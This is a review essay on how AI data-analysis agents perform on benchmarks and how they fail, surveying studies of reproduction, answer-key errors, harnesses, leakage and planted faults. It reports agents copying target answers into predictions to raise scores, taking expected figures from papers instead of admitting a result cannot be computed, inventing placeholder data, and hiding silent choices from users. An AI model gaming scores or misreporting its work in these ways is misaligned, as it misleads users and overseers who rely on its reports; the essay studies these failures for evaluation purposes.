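Agents do best when someone else has already designed the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the original data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and set them 221 tasks of reproducing particular results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, averaged over three runs. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent.

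Much of the difference came from whether each agent could get the papers' old code to run. The code often looked for files in a folder on the author's computer or needed software that was not installed. Claude Code fixed every such problem and answered every task, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8 per cent of tasks. Of the answers they gave, 24.5 per cent of Codex's and 6.6 per cent of Claude Code's were wrong.

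A paper counted as reproduced only if every task from it was right. Claude Code reproduced 78.0 per cent of papers and Codex 35.8 per cent. With about four tasks per paper, the rates would be roughly 76 per cent for Claude Code (0.934⁴) and 15 per cent for Codex (0.621⁴) if errors were independent. Codex probably did better than that because its failures clustered within papers, since a package that won't run makes it fail every task in one paper without affecting the others.

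Rerunning code is easier than designing an analysis because the code already contains the decisions. If an analyst at the shop had left a working script, they would already have chosen the files, removed the repeated customers and defined revenue. An agent would only have to run the script and find the right line in the output. The usual problems at that stage are missing packages and wrong file paths, which cause error messages, whereas a badly chosen definition of revenue does not. In BixBench3, agents had a description of the methods but had to write the code themselves, and the best agent produced less than half of the results. The two tests differ in many other ways, including the amount of data, so having the code explains only part of the gap.

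Alizadeh and colleagues also selected the tasks to suit their question. They included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, but otherwise kept only results that came out identical when people ran the code three times. The 93.4 per cent therefore measures how well an agent reruns material known to give consistent results, not how much of social science can be reproduced.

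On the ten impossible tasks, both agents correctly reported every time that the result could not be reproduced. When the researchers repeated the test with the published paper included, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 per cent and Codex's to 90.0 per cent. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but people create the same situation whenever they ask an agent to check a figure and tell it what the figure should be.

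### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmark makers also make mistakes in the material they write. Ma and colleagues cite rates of 52.8 per cent for such errors in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8 per cent in Spider 2.0-Snow, two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a single database query.

So many errors make the scores hard to interpret. If every faulty item in BIRD Mini-Dev had a wrong stored answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score 47.2 per cent, and it could score higher only by repeating some of the wrong answers. The actual limit is less clear, because an item with an ambiguous question can still have a defensible stored answer. Ma and colleagues say that such errors inflate reported accuracy, but errors can also lower it, as the unclear instructions did in the Eurostat test.

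The newer benchmarks check their answers by having people solve the tasks independently. For KramaBench, a second person attempted each task without using the first person's solution, and a third compared the two solutions. For DataSpace, two experts from a group of 11 solved each task before seeing the stored answer, and both then had to agree that it was right. These checks should catch slips and ambiguous wording, but two experts who share a mistaken assumption can still approve a wrong answer. The remaining errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. An agent that scores 82 can gain at most 18 points, and it may have to give the same wrong answers as the key to get some of them.

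### Answers that don't need the data

An agent can also get the right answer without analysing the data. If someone asked whether the shop sold more in December than in February, an agent could guess December without opening the files and would probably be right. Nie and colleagues measured how often this happens by withholding the data files from three benchmarks. On QRData, a set of questions about statistics and causes, average accuracy fell by 40.5 per cent, so the models kept about 60 per cent of their usual score without any data. Accuracy fell by 44.4 per cent on DiscoveryBench and by 86.8 per cent on DAEval.

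Lucky guesses account for part of this, because some QRData questions are multiple choice. General knowledge and memory of the published answers may account for the rest. Nie and colleagues dropped every question that at least three of five models could answer without the files. On the remaining QRData questions, the models' accuracy was up to 21 per cent lower than before in relative terms.

More recent tests seem harder to pass by guessing. In the five benchmarks that Sourati and colleagues used, agents were right in 7 per cent of the runs in which they answered without opening any data, compared with 44 per cent of those in which they looked at the data first. The comparison is imperfect because the models chose when to skip the data, and the ones that skipped it most were not the strongest. On LongDS, the models that Xu, Lu and colleagues tested without the data scored almost zero.

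A related problem is leakage. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in later models' training data. An agent with internet access may also find the answers online. Ma and colleagues switched off network access because the correct labels for one of their datasets are available online. Lai and colleagues replaced the real names and numbers in a fifth of the KramaBench tasks with invented ones but kept the tasks' structure. They took the resulting score changes, of up to 43 per cent, as a sign that agents rely too much on prior knowledge.

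Alizadeh and colleagues found no sign of leakage in the social science test. Claude Code did about as well on papers published after its training data ended (96.2 per cent of tasks) as on earlier ones (93.3 per cent). It correctly gave the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1 per cent of the papers when names were removed from the files.

Training on similar questions can make a benchmark less useful even if no answers leak. Nie and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 worked examples that other models had generated from part of QRData and DABStep. Its score on DABStep's hard questions rose from 2.9 to 33.1 per cent, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. The model also improved on other tests, so it may well have become better at data analysis in general. But its training included questions about the same payments data, so a company whose files are unfamiliar to the model shouldn't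 expect as large a gain.

### The same model in different harnesses

A benchmark score belongs to a model and a harness together. Sun and colleagues tested three models in four harnesses on 344 tasks from 15 fields, including real business tasks from the Chinese financial company Ant Group. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 46.7 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
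| DA-Agent | 46.1 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Code | 46.6 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Codex | 31.6 | 48.8 | 39.9 |

Most of the differences are small, but Claude lost about 15 points in Codex, where it often stopped early without producing a solution, while Kimi had its best score there. Someone who tested the models only in Codex would conclude that Kimi was far better than Claude, but someone who used only Claude Code would put Claude slightly ahead. Li and colleagues found a similar spread on DataSpace, where the model MiMo-V2.5 scored 31 per cent in Smolagents and 46 per cent in Grok Build.

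The largest contrast is between GPT-5.5's scores in two harnesses. It scored 22 on KramaBench in the plain harness that Sourati and colleagues used, and 74 per cent in Codex on the ten DAB queries adapted from KramaBench. Those queries come with hints and a different scoring rule, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the questions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. In the plain harness, GPT-5.5 answered 54 per cent of the tasks across five benchmarks without opening any data, although its instructions said to compute the answer.

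Sourati and colleagues also tried a harness in which a planner splits up the question, specialist agents work on the parts, and a verifier checks their results. It raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy by 35 points because it made the model look at the data. The three strongest models already looked at the data almost every time, and the harness lowered their accuracy by an average of 5 points. A change that helps one model may therefore have no effect on another, or make it less accurate. ClickHouse has published its test harness so that other companies can try different models on their own data warehouses.

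## What went wrong in failed runs

Benchmark scores don't show how agents went wrong, so researchers examine the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures into categories. Most have a language model do the bulk of the reading because transcripts are long. In BixBench3, for instance, Koch and colleagues counted an average of 695 model turns per run.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, an agent that analyses each data file and then repeatedly checks its plan against the results it gets. They ran it with a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8 per cent) were silent errors that the agent's own checks did not stop. Silent errors and non-deliveries together made up 46.4 per cent of all DS-STAR's runs. Five other agents did worse with the same model, with combined rates of up to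 83.0 per cent.

The audit puts each silent error into one of five categories. The shop's revenue question could go wrong in all of them:

- Wrong scope or selection: the agent reads `orders.csv` when the final figures are in `orders_final.csv`, or it counts cancelled orders.
- Wrong transformation: the join repeats 60 orders.
- Wrong calculation: the agent works out growth as a percentage of this year's revenue instead of last year's.
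- Wrong output: the agent computes the regional figures correctly but returns only the total.
- Fabricated or unsupported data: the agent can't open the customer file and makes up the regions.

Scope or selection errors were the most common, affecting 17.6 per cent of delivered answers (roughly 170 runs). Transformation errors affected 12.4 per cent (roughly 120 runs), and the other three categories together affected 11.8 per cent (roughly 115 runs).

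One agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other. The resulting table had 25 rows instead of five.

The category figures are rough. Yan and colleagues don't report who assigned the categories or how often two readers would have agreed. The audit also leaves out wrong answers that earned partial credit. The shop's wrong answer of $53,000, for example, would have scored 0.94 on KramaBench, so the audit would not have included it.

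### Wrong plans and faulty code

In Ma and colleagues' work on DAB, two team members read 30 failed runs on the book review questions and defined five kinds of failure. GPT-5 then applied these definitions to 196 failed runs, at most one for each combination of agent and question.

An agent can fail before it makes any plan, for example by refusing the task. It can make a plan that would give the wrong answer even if carried out perfectly. It can have a sound plan but take the data from the wrong place. It can also have the right plan and data but carry out the work badly, which includes runtime errors such as time-outs.

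One faulty plan was for calculating the average rating of books from a given decade. The agent averaged the reviews of each book and then averaged those averages, when it should have averaged all the reviews directly. If one book has 100 reviews averaging 4.0 and another has a single review of 5.0, the average of all the reviews is 4.01, but the average of the two books' ratings is 4.5.

In one data selection error, an agent looked for a book's language in the `description` column when it was in `details`. In a typical implementation error, a search pattern for the year of publication picked up digits from the book's ISBN. On a set of cancer data, a pattern for MALE also matched FEMALE, so the agent mislabelled patients. Agents nearly always used such patterns to extract facts from text. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a language model extract them instead, and only on a set of news articles.

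GPT-5 attributed 57 per cent of the wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31 per cent to a wrong plan and 11 per cent to the wrong data.

One of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels on 30 runs. The researcher's judgement matched the label exactly on 20 runs (67 per cent), partly on three and not at all on seven. With a sample this small, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be from about 50 to 80 per cent.

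A second judge, GPT-5.4, attributed 44 per cent of the wrong answers to implementation, 42 per cent to the plan and 13 per cent to the wrong data. Both judges attributed few of the failures to data selection, but the first found faulty implementation nearly twice as common as a wrong plan, while GPT-5.4 found them about equally common. The two are hard to separate, since averaging the books first could be a bad plan or a bad way of carrying out the plan to "average the ratings".

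Researchers often measure this kind of agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges agreed only moderately on plans, data selection and implementation, with kappas between 0.42 and 0.46. For example, if each judge blamed the plan in 40 per cent of runs, they would agree on 52 per cent of runs by chance (0.4² + 0.6²), and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they actually agreed on about 73 per cent.

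The low figure for data selection can't be compared directly with the DS-STAR audit, where scope or selection made up 42 per cent of silent errors, because the categories differ. An agent that wrongly counts cancelled orders has still used the right table, so Ma and colleagues' definitions would probably make this a wrong plan, while the DS-STAR audit would count it under "scope". The DAB agents also had a description of every database, whereas KramaBench agents may have to search through more than a thousand files.

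### Too many results, or too few

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 97 biology tasks, divided into 662 subtasks that the agent receives one after another in the same session. For a sample of 150 subtasks, Claude Opus 5 labelled every attempt that scored below 0.7. It could give each attempt up to five labels from a list of 13 kinds of failure, ten of them taken from BixBench3, and had to support each label with a quotation from the transcript.

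In every combination, the most common failure was submitting far more or far fewer results than the subtask called for. This accounted for 25 to 71 per cent of the labels. For example, a subtask might ask for the few genes that distinguish each group of cells, and the agent would return the same number of top-ranked genes for every group. Such a list may well include the right genes, but most of the genes on it are not ones the subtask asked for.

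Shaked and Nagisetty also looked for kinds of failure that their list might have missed. They had a model describe how each failed answer differed from the correct one, then used a clustering program to group similar descriptions. The 12 usable groups covered 42 per cent of the failed attempts. Most of the others failed in ways too rare to form a group, so even a long list of categories misses many failures.

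In one group of failed runs, agents tested only the genes on a list they had written themselves, so they could not find any others. In another, they skipped the correction for testing many genes at once and reported several times as many genes as they should have. Testing 20,000 genes at a 5 per cent threshold will flag about 1,000 of them even if none really differs, which is why statisticians use a stricter threshold.

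Some agents answered from memory instead of from the data. They added well-known genes to the computed list, or wrote the whole answer without opening the files. For most combinations, this accounted for 3 to 15 per cent of the grouped attempts. Grok 4.3 was the exception, with half of its grouped attempts written from memory. Synthetic or placeholder output also made up 20 per cent of its labels on the original list, compared with at most 7 per cent for any other combination. Answers from memory are hard to spot because they contain the genes a biologist would expect from a textbook.

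Shaked and Nagisetty checked the judge by having it label 100 attempts twice, and the kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.76. This is higher than in the DAB study, but the test was easier because both sets came from the same model. They could match even if the model mislabelled the same kind of failure both times. Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare the judge's labels with those of human readers.

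### Runs that get stuck

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label all 260 runs in BixBench3, including the successful ones. Four of their ten labels describe how the run progressed: the agent couldn't get the software or files it needed into working order, stopped before it had written all the results, wasted its time, or kept repeating a command that had already failed. The other six describe the analysis:

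- The agent misread the input, for example by confusing samples.
- It used a different method from the one in the instructions.
- It used the right method with the wrong settings or comparisons.
- It left out some of the data.
- It saved the results in the wrong format.
- It wrote synthetic or placeholder values.

Stopping early and repeating failed commands were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. Among the 65 highest-scoring runs, only one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a command. But wrong settings were less common in the lowest-scoring runs, probably because an agent has to get quite far into an analysis before it can choose them.

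A format error can greatly lower an agent's ranking even when its analysis is sound. On three tasks, Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the required format. In one of them, it replaced column names such as `col0_tpm` with its own labels, so the grading program treated the columns as missing. Opus 5 came seventh overall, but it would have come second if Koch and colleagues had excluded those three tasks for every model.

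Models with more failure labels had lower average scores (correlation −0.92), but the judge received a summary of the grades before it assigned the labels, which could have inflated the correlation. Koch and colleagues checked the grading of result files against expert opinion but report no such check for the failure labels.

Sun and colleagues also sort failed runs on AgenticDataBench into ten categories. Three are for runs that exceed an overall limit, exceed the time limit for a single step, or never recover from an error message. The other seven are for mistakes in particular skills, such as reading file formats, merging tables or building models. Data analysis, which includes summarising and statistical calculation, accounted for the largest share of failures, although agents used some other skills more often. Time limits mattered most in the marketing tasks, where agents kept reloading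 files of about a gigabyte.

### Faults that raise the score

Suppose the shop wants to predict which orders customers will return. The order file has a refund date column, which staff fill in only after a return. A model that uses this column will identify past returns almost perfectly but will be useless for new orders, because their refund date is always blank. This is an example of leakage, in which a model uses information that won't be available when it makes real predictions.

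A study from October 2026 suggests that such faults are common. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a digest entry with two AI-written summaries of the study, reports that most of the solutions agents produced for 220 data science tasks had at least one methodological fault, such as leakage or improper validation. This was also true of stronger models and more complex harnesses. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy scores. The summaries give no exact rates, so "most" could mean anything from slightly more than half to nearly all.

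*LeakBench* (2026), which tests agents that build prediction models from hospital records, also found that the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its leakage audit. They passed 67 to 83 per cent of the individual checks but often missed the decisive one. On records of 430,731 hospital admissions, agents used variables such as the length of the patient's stay, which isn't known until the patient leaves. Leakage raised one common measure of accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised another, the area under the ROC curve, by only 0.07, so anyone who looked only at that measure might not have noticed the leakage.

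Forward selection, a much older statistical procedure, also chose the invalid variables. It builds a model by adding one variable at a time, always taking the one that improves the score most. This suggests that the problem comes largely from searching for the highest score without ruling out invalid variables, and not from anything peculiar to language models.

An audit of failed runs would tend to miss leakage, because a model with leakage may look like one of the best. This limitation applies to Yan and colleagues, who began with runs that scored zero, and to Ma and colleagues, who began with wrong answers.

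### How the categories fit together

The studies divide up failures differently, but their categories roughly correspond:

| Where the run went wrong | Yan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Koch and colleagues; Shaked and Nagisetty | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the question | Scope or calculation | Incorrect plan | Wrong method; wrong selection criterion | By skill involved |
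| Choice of files, columns or rows | Scope or selection | Incorrect data selection | Misread input; incomplete data | By skill involved |
| Processing and calculation | Transformation; calculation | Incorrect implementation | Wrong settings | By skill involved |
| Form or number of results | Output | No separate category | Wrong format; too many or too few results | By skill involved |
| Invented values | Fabricated or unsupported data | No separate category | Synthetic or placeholder output | No separate category |
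| Progress of the run | Other failures | No plan; runtime error | Setup failure; early stop; wasted time; repeated failed command | Overall limit; step time limit; failed self-repair |

Yan and colleagues would classify the shop's faulty join as a transformation error, Ma and colleagues as an implementation error, and Sun and colleagues as a data manipulation error. Koch and colleagues' judge might classify it as misread input, because the agent wrongly assumed one row per customer. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match. None of the columns has a separate category for leakage.

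The percentages are also shares of failures, so the percentage for one kind of failure can rise even when that kind becomes less common. When Yan and colleagues ran the same model in their own harness, scope or selection errors fell from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent of delivered answers but rose from 42 to 56 per cent of silent errors, because other silent errors fell faster.

### Why a label doesn't establish a cause

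The fault a judge finds in a failed run may not explain the failure. A judge told that a run failed will look for a fault and can usually find one, and Shaked and Nagisetty's judge was even given the correct answer. In the shop example, the average order value was correct despite the faulty join.

To tell whether a fault matters, researchers need to know how often it also occurs in successful runs. If an agent looked only at the first few rows of the data in 30 out of 100 failed runs and 30 out of 100 successful ones, this wouldn't explain the failures. Koch and colleagues' results allow this comparison, unlike those of Yan, Ma, Shaked and their co-authors, who labelled only failures.

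A run may contain more than one mistake. If a faulty join repeats 60 orders and the agent also counts cancelled ones, correcting the join still leaves the revenue wrong. An audit that assigns one main category per run would record only one of these mistakes.

Some runs fail for reasons outside the agent's reasoning. Shaked and Nagisetty attributed two groups of failures, 379 attempts in total, to tool outages and set these aside. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the DA-Agent harness stopped any step that took longer than a minute. This could interrupt the training of a large prediction model, and the agent would then use a simpler one. A reader might conclude that the agent was bad at modelling when it mainly needed more time.

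The same wrong answer can also have different causes. Without the hints file, agents never discovered the damaged contract numbers in DAB's government spending data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22.7 tool calls per run, down from 48.9 with the hints. With the hints, agents knew about the damage but still got at least half of the answers wrong. A warning would help agents that don't know about the damage, but they would still need a better way to repair the numbers.

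*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study in which users pressed agents to keep raising their score on a file that included the correct answers. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, agents took shortcuts in 403 runs, mostly by copying those answers into their predictions or training on them. Stronger models took shortcuts more often. When the researchers ran the tasks again with an explicit instruction not to use the answers, the shortcuts mostly stopped. This suggests that the agents could do the task properly but didn't assume the rule without being told.

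## Experiments with planted faults and missing information

To plant a fault, researchers take a task with a known answer and change one thing in the data, the tools or the question. They then run the agent on both versions. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the change. A transcript of a failed run can't show this, because it doesn't include what the agent would have done with sound data or a clearer question.

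Suppose researchers delete the region column from a shop's customer file and ask an agent for revenue by region. The agent should reply that the files don't contain the regions. If the researchers instead keep the column and shuffle the rows, the agent should give the same figures as before. They could also shuffle the amounts among the orders to see whether the agent reports regional differences that are due only to chance.

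Several of these experiments assess more than the final answer, because an agent can notice a fault without mentioning it, or mention it and still report a figure.

### Questions the files can no longer answer

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered tasks from two existing sets of questions about spreadsheets and CSV files. They produced 2,340 altered tasks with 19 kinds of change. Twelve kinds (1,135 tasks) leave the right answer as it was. The other seven (1,205 tasks) make the question unanswerable:

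| Change | Tasks | What it would look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A needed column doesn't exist | 396 | The customer file has no regions |
| Needed values are blank | 282 | The amounts for March are empty |
| Two different columns have the same name | 208 | Amounts with and without tax are both called "amount" |
| Two records of one fact disagree | 148 | Order 5001 is $50 in one row and $80 in another |
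| Data for a later step is missing | 121 | The agent can add up revenue by region but has no staff numbers to work out revenue per employee |
| A needed file is missing | 32 | The folder has no customer file |
| Headings or sheet names are missing | 18 | Twelve monthly sheets are now one sheet with no months |

A language model made the changes, and a program and a second model checked them. Human experts then voted on whether each task was valid, and Shi and colleagues kept those with at least 90 per cent of the votes in favour. This removed about 14 per cent of the candidate tasks.

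Eight models attempted the tasks, and a judge model scored their responses. A model earned one point for refusing with the right reason or asking for what was missing, half a point for pointing out the problem but giving a speculative or substitute answer, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, averaging 24.2 out of 100, and the other seven scored between 6.0 and 14.9. GPT-5.5 fully refused about one task in six and gave no valid refusal on roughly two thirds. Some of the responses without a refusal were empty or unusable. But on one of the two question sets, about three quarters of such responses across all models were ordinary-looking answers that gave no sign of a problem.

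Models were much worse at spotting conflicting information than missing information. The average score was 16.5 for missing information and 0.5 for conflicting values or column names. This is probably because code often fails when a column is missing, but adds two conflicting amounts for one order without raising an error.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to report the share of high performers in a file of staff evaluations. The altered file had two columns called "Total Score". The pandas library adds a suffix to a repeated column name, so the second one appeared as "Total Score.1". GPT-5.5 compared the two and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the column without the suffix, as though the suffix showed which one was right, and reported 58.48 per cent without mentioning the choice in its answer. The other column would have given 69.79 per cent.

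Some of the expected refusals are debatable. In another task, the altered file had transaction counts for 21 suppliers but amounts for only 20, and a Gemini model averaged the 20 amounts. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure because the average for all 21 is unknown. Many analysts would also average the 20, but they should say that one is missing. Scores rose considerably when the prompt warned models about such changes, especially for stronger models, but remained low. So models fail partly because they don't look for these faults unless told to.

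### Changes that should not affect the answer

The other 12 changes test whether a model can still solve a task when the same data looks different. Some shuffle the rows or columns, replace a column name with a synonym, or convert the units. Others reshape a table, split it across files or sheets, or add irrelevant columns and rows. Shi and colleagues counted how often a model failed an altered task after solving the original.

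Claude Sonnet 5 was the most stable, failing 9.1 per cent of these tasks. Six models failed between 10.6 and 16.8 per cent, and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 37.0 per cent. Some of these failures come from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, ranked sixth of the eight for stability, so a model that is good at one of these skills may be mediocre at the other.

For all eight models, the most harmful change was adding rows whose labels show they aren't real records. If the shop's order file ended with a row labelled "Total" containing $50,000, an agent that added up the whole column would report $100,000. Shuffling rows or columns and renaming headers did comparatively little harm.

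### Errors with and without a message

A tool can also fail when the data is sound. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In most trials, one tool call went wrong partway through the task. The agent either received an error message or got a wrong value of the right type from a call that seemed to succeed. For example, a number might be 20 to 60 per cent too high or too low, or a list missing an item.

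Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of those with a wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had worked properly. The wrong value therefore raised the rate by 32 percentage points, and the error message by about 65. The rate was almost the same for messages about a time-out, a missing tool and a renamed parameter.

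A judge model labelled whether each agent had noticed a problem, based on the agent's text. Its labels matched a human reader's on 86 per cent of a sample, but it would have missed cases where an agent noticed a problem and didn't write it down. The tasks weren't data analysis, and most of the models were older or small, so the exact rates may not carry over to current data agents.

The wrong values seemed to have little effect on the final state of the files, bookings and accounts. After a wrong value, this state matched that of a normal run 60.4 per cent of the time, while two normal runs matched each other 63.3 per cent of the time. However, this measure leaves out what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it leaves the account unchanged but misinforms the user. In data analysis the report is usually all the user gets, so the measure would miss most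 of the harm.

Kraishan also added an instruction asking the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. In trials with wrong values, agents noticed a problem 59.6 per cent of the time with this instruction and 60.6 per cent without it. The test covered only two versions of one Claude model, so a different wording or model might do better.

### Wrong counts from a service that seems to work

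Some of Kraishan's wrong values clashed with something the agent could see, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. The faults in AgentOrchBench, which Dip and colleagues built to test their harness, give no such clue. The agent has to find out how many of 400 catalogue records match two or three conditions by querying a data service that returns only a count. In a faulted run, the service might ignore one condition and return a count that is too high, along with the usual success signal. Repeating the query gives the same wrong count.

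Seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, reported a wrong count in an average of 74.0 per cent of runs with a planted fault. The rate for individual models ranged from 32 to 87 per cent.

The fault shows up only if someone sends further queries. Suppose 250 of the shop's orders came from the North, and 20 of those were cancelled. An agent asks for cancelled orders from the North, but the service ignores "cancelled" and returns 250. The harness can then ask for orders from the North that were not cancelled. The two counts should add up to all the orders from the North:

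cancelled + not cancelled = all orders from the North

If the service ignores the condition again, the sum is 250 + 250 = 500, but a query for all orders from the North returns 250, so at least one of the results must be wrong.

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of using this check:

| What the agent received | Wrong answers in faulted runs | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.0% | 84.9% |
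| General caution and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning that this count had failed the check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| No access to the failed count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did little to stop agents from giving a number, apparently because they assumed that the task required one. They did notice the warning. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned it. Permission to abstain worked only when agents also had evidence against the particular count. Even then, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 per cent, depending on the model.

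Three newer models from OpenAI also reported wrong counts in 59 to 89 per cent of faulted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, but the warning helped it most, cutting its wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 per cent. Adding permission to abstain cut them to 2.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave wrong answers 45.1 per cent of the time with both the warning and permission to abstain. When these models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent. They probably abstained on most tasks, including fault-free ones.

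### The cost of withholding a figure

In SilentGuard, the harness makes the decision instead of the model. It runs the check after each count and repeats the check once if the count fails. If the count fails again, the harness hides it. The harness accepts only a count that has passed, and after rejecting two unchecked counts, it answers that the number cannot be determined.

SilentGuard also lost some correct answers, which fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent of faulted runs. It prevented about five wrong answers for every correct one it lost. With SilentGuard, the user received no number in 95.8 per cent of faulted runs.

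The trade-off was worse for faults that SilentGuard wasn't designed to catch. After finalising the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, but correct ones fell from 38.9 to 19.0 per cent, so SilentGuard prevented fewer than two wrong answers for each correct one it lost. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that the check can't detect. For example, if a search matches every word with the same stem as the one requested, its counts will be too high but will still add up.

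An alternative version tried to repair the number by counting another way. On the new faults, it returned 79 correct counts out of 216, compared with SilentGuard's 41. But it also returned 102 wrong counts, 49 of them marked as verified.

### When the agent can't get the data

An agent that can't get the data it needs may also make it up. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave the coding agent Qwen Code six tasks in which it had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and test it. In one version of each task, the service refused access, so any result file the agent wrote would contain invented data.

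The agent wrote a result file despite the error in two of six runs with the model Qwen3-8B and three of six with the larger Qwen3-32B. Woo and colleagues then had the software that runs the model repeat the error in a new message. The message added that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user. In all 12 runs with this message, the agent reported the problem and wrote no result file.

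Twelve runs are too few to estimate how often agents invent data, and Woo and colleagues treat the result as descriptive. Both models are also small. The stronger agents in the social science test, Claude Code and Codex, correctly reported all ten impossible tasks when they didn't have the published paper. The added message told the agent what to do, so the experiment shows that these models can follow such an instruction, but not that they can work out for themselves when to stop.

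### Questions with more than one reading

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave agents usable data but an unclear question, whereas the experiments so far paired a clear question with faulty data or tools. The agents had to build prediction models, such as one for bicycle rentals.

In 51 tasks, the agent had no way to tell which column to predict. For example, the original bicycle task asks the agent to predict the column `count`. The altered version renames that column `val_1`, adds an invented column `val_2` with the same spread of values, and asks the agent to "predict value". Nothing in the files shows which column the user means, so the agent should ask or at least mention the problem.

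The five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of runs. Nothing distinguishes the right column, so an agent that picks one will be wrong about half the time. It is more revealing that each agent picked one of the two and carried on in at least 85 per cent of runs. At most 4 per cent of any agent's final answers mentioned the choice in a way that would let the user change it, although the transcripts sometimes showed that the agent had noticed the ambiguity.

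In another 61 tasks, the agent didn't know how its predictions would be scored, for example on the accuracy of its probabilities or only on whether its yes-or-no answers were right. Agents aimed for a different measure from the intended one in 5 to 18 per cent of runs. In another 8 to 49 per cent, they submitted something trivial, such as the same prediction for every case. Stoisser and colleagues count both as silent failures, but the trivial submissions probably have little to do with not knowing the scoring method. GPT-5.4 Nano made them in 49 per cent of runs when it didn't know the method and in 46 per cent when it could ask about it.

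### Asking for clarification

The agents predicted the wrong column far less often when they could ask one question and get a truthful answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate fell from 39 to 4 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4's fell from 63 to 24 per cent. Real users may answer slowly or vaguely, so Stoisser and colleagues treat this as a test of whether the missing information is what the agents need, not as a forecast of how well they would do at work.

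Agents were poor at judging when to ask questions. If the prompt encouraged questions, they also asked them on clear tasks. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions in the column tasks were about style. With a prompt that discouraged needless questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94 per cent of unclear column tasks and in no clear ones. But with the same kind of prompt in the scoring tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5 per cent of unclear cases and GPT-5.4 in none. A user who knows what "revenue" should include does better to say so at the start than to rely on the agent to ask.

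### How realistic the planted faults are

The rates in these experiments depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant. A third of the unanswerable tasks in TrustDABench lack a needed column, which is one of the easier faults to notice. The average scores would have been lower with more conflicting records and fewer missing columns. Stoisser and colleagues caution that their figures don't measure how common the problem is in everyday data science.

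At least one of the planted faults is common in real services. Dip and colleagues sent queries with small mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them gave a wrong result at least once without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. The other faults in AgentOrchBench imitate known kinds of software bugs, but Dip and colleagues did not measure how often most of them occur in real services.

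They also gave agents slightly wrong instructions for nine of the real databases. The seven open models then reported a wrong count 89.8 per cent of the time, although they were right 92.1 per cent of the time with the proper instructions. SilentGuard cut the wrong answers to 21.3 per cent and raised the correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. It did so well here because it could check the filter's name against the database's published list and reject a wrong name before sending the query. When a service publishes such a list, this simple check can recover the right answer instead of just withholding a wrong one.

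Planted faults can be easier or harder to handle than natural ones. Kraishan's wrong numbers were at least 20 per cent off, while the shop's faulty join made revenue only 6 per cent too high. But TrustDABench removes every reliable way to recover the answer, whereas in a real file with two amounts for the same order, a date or a note might show which one is the correction.

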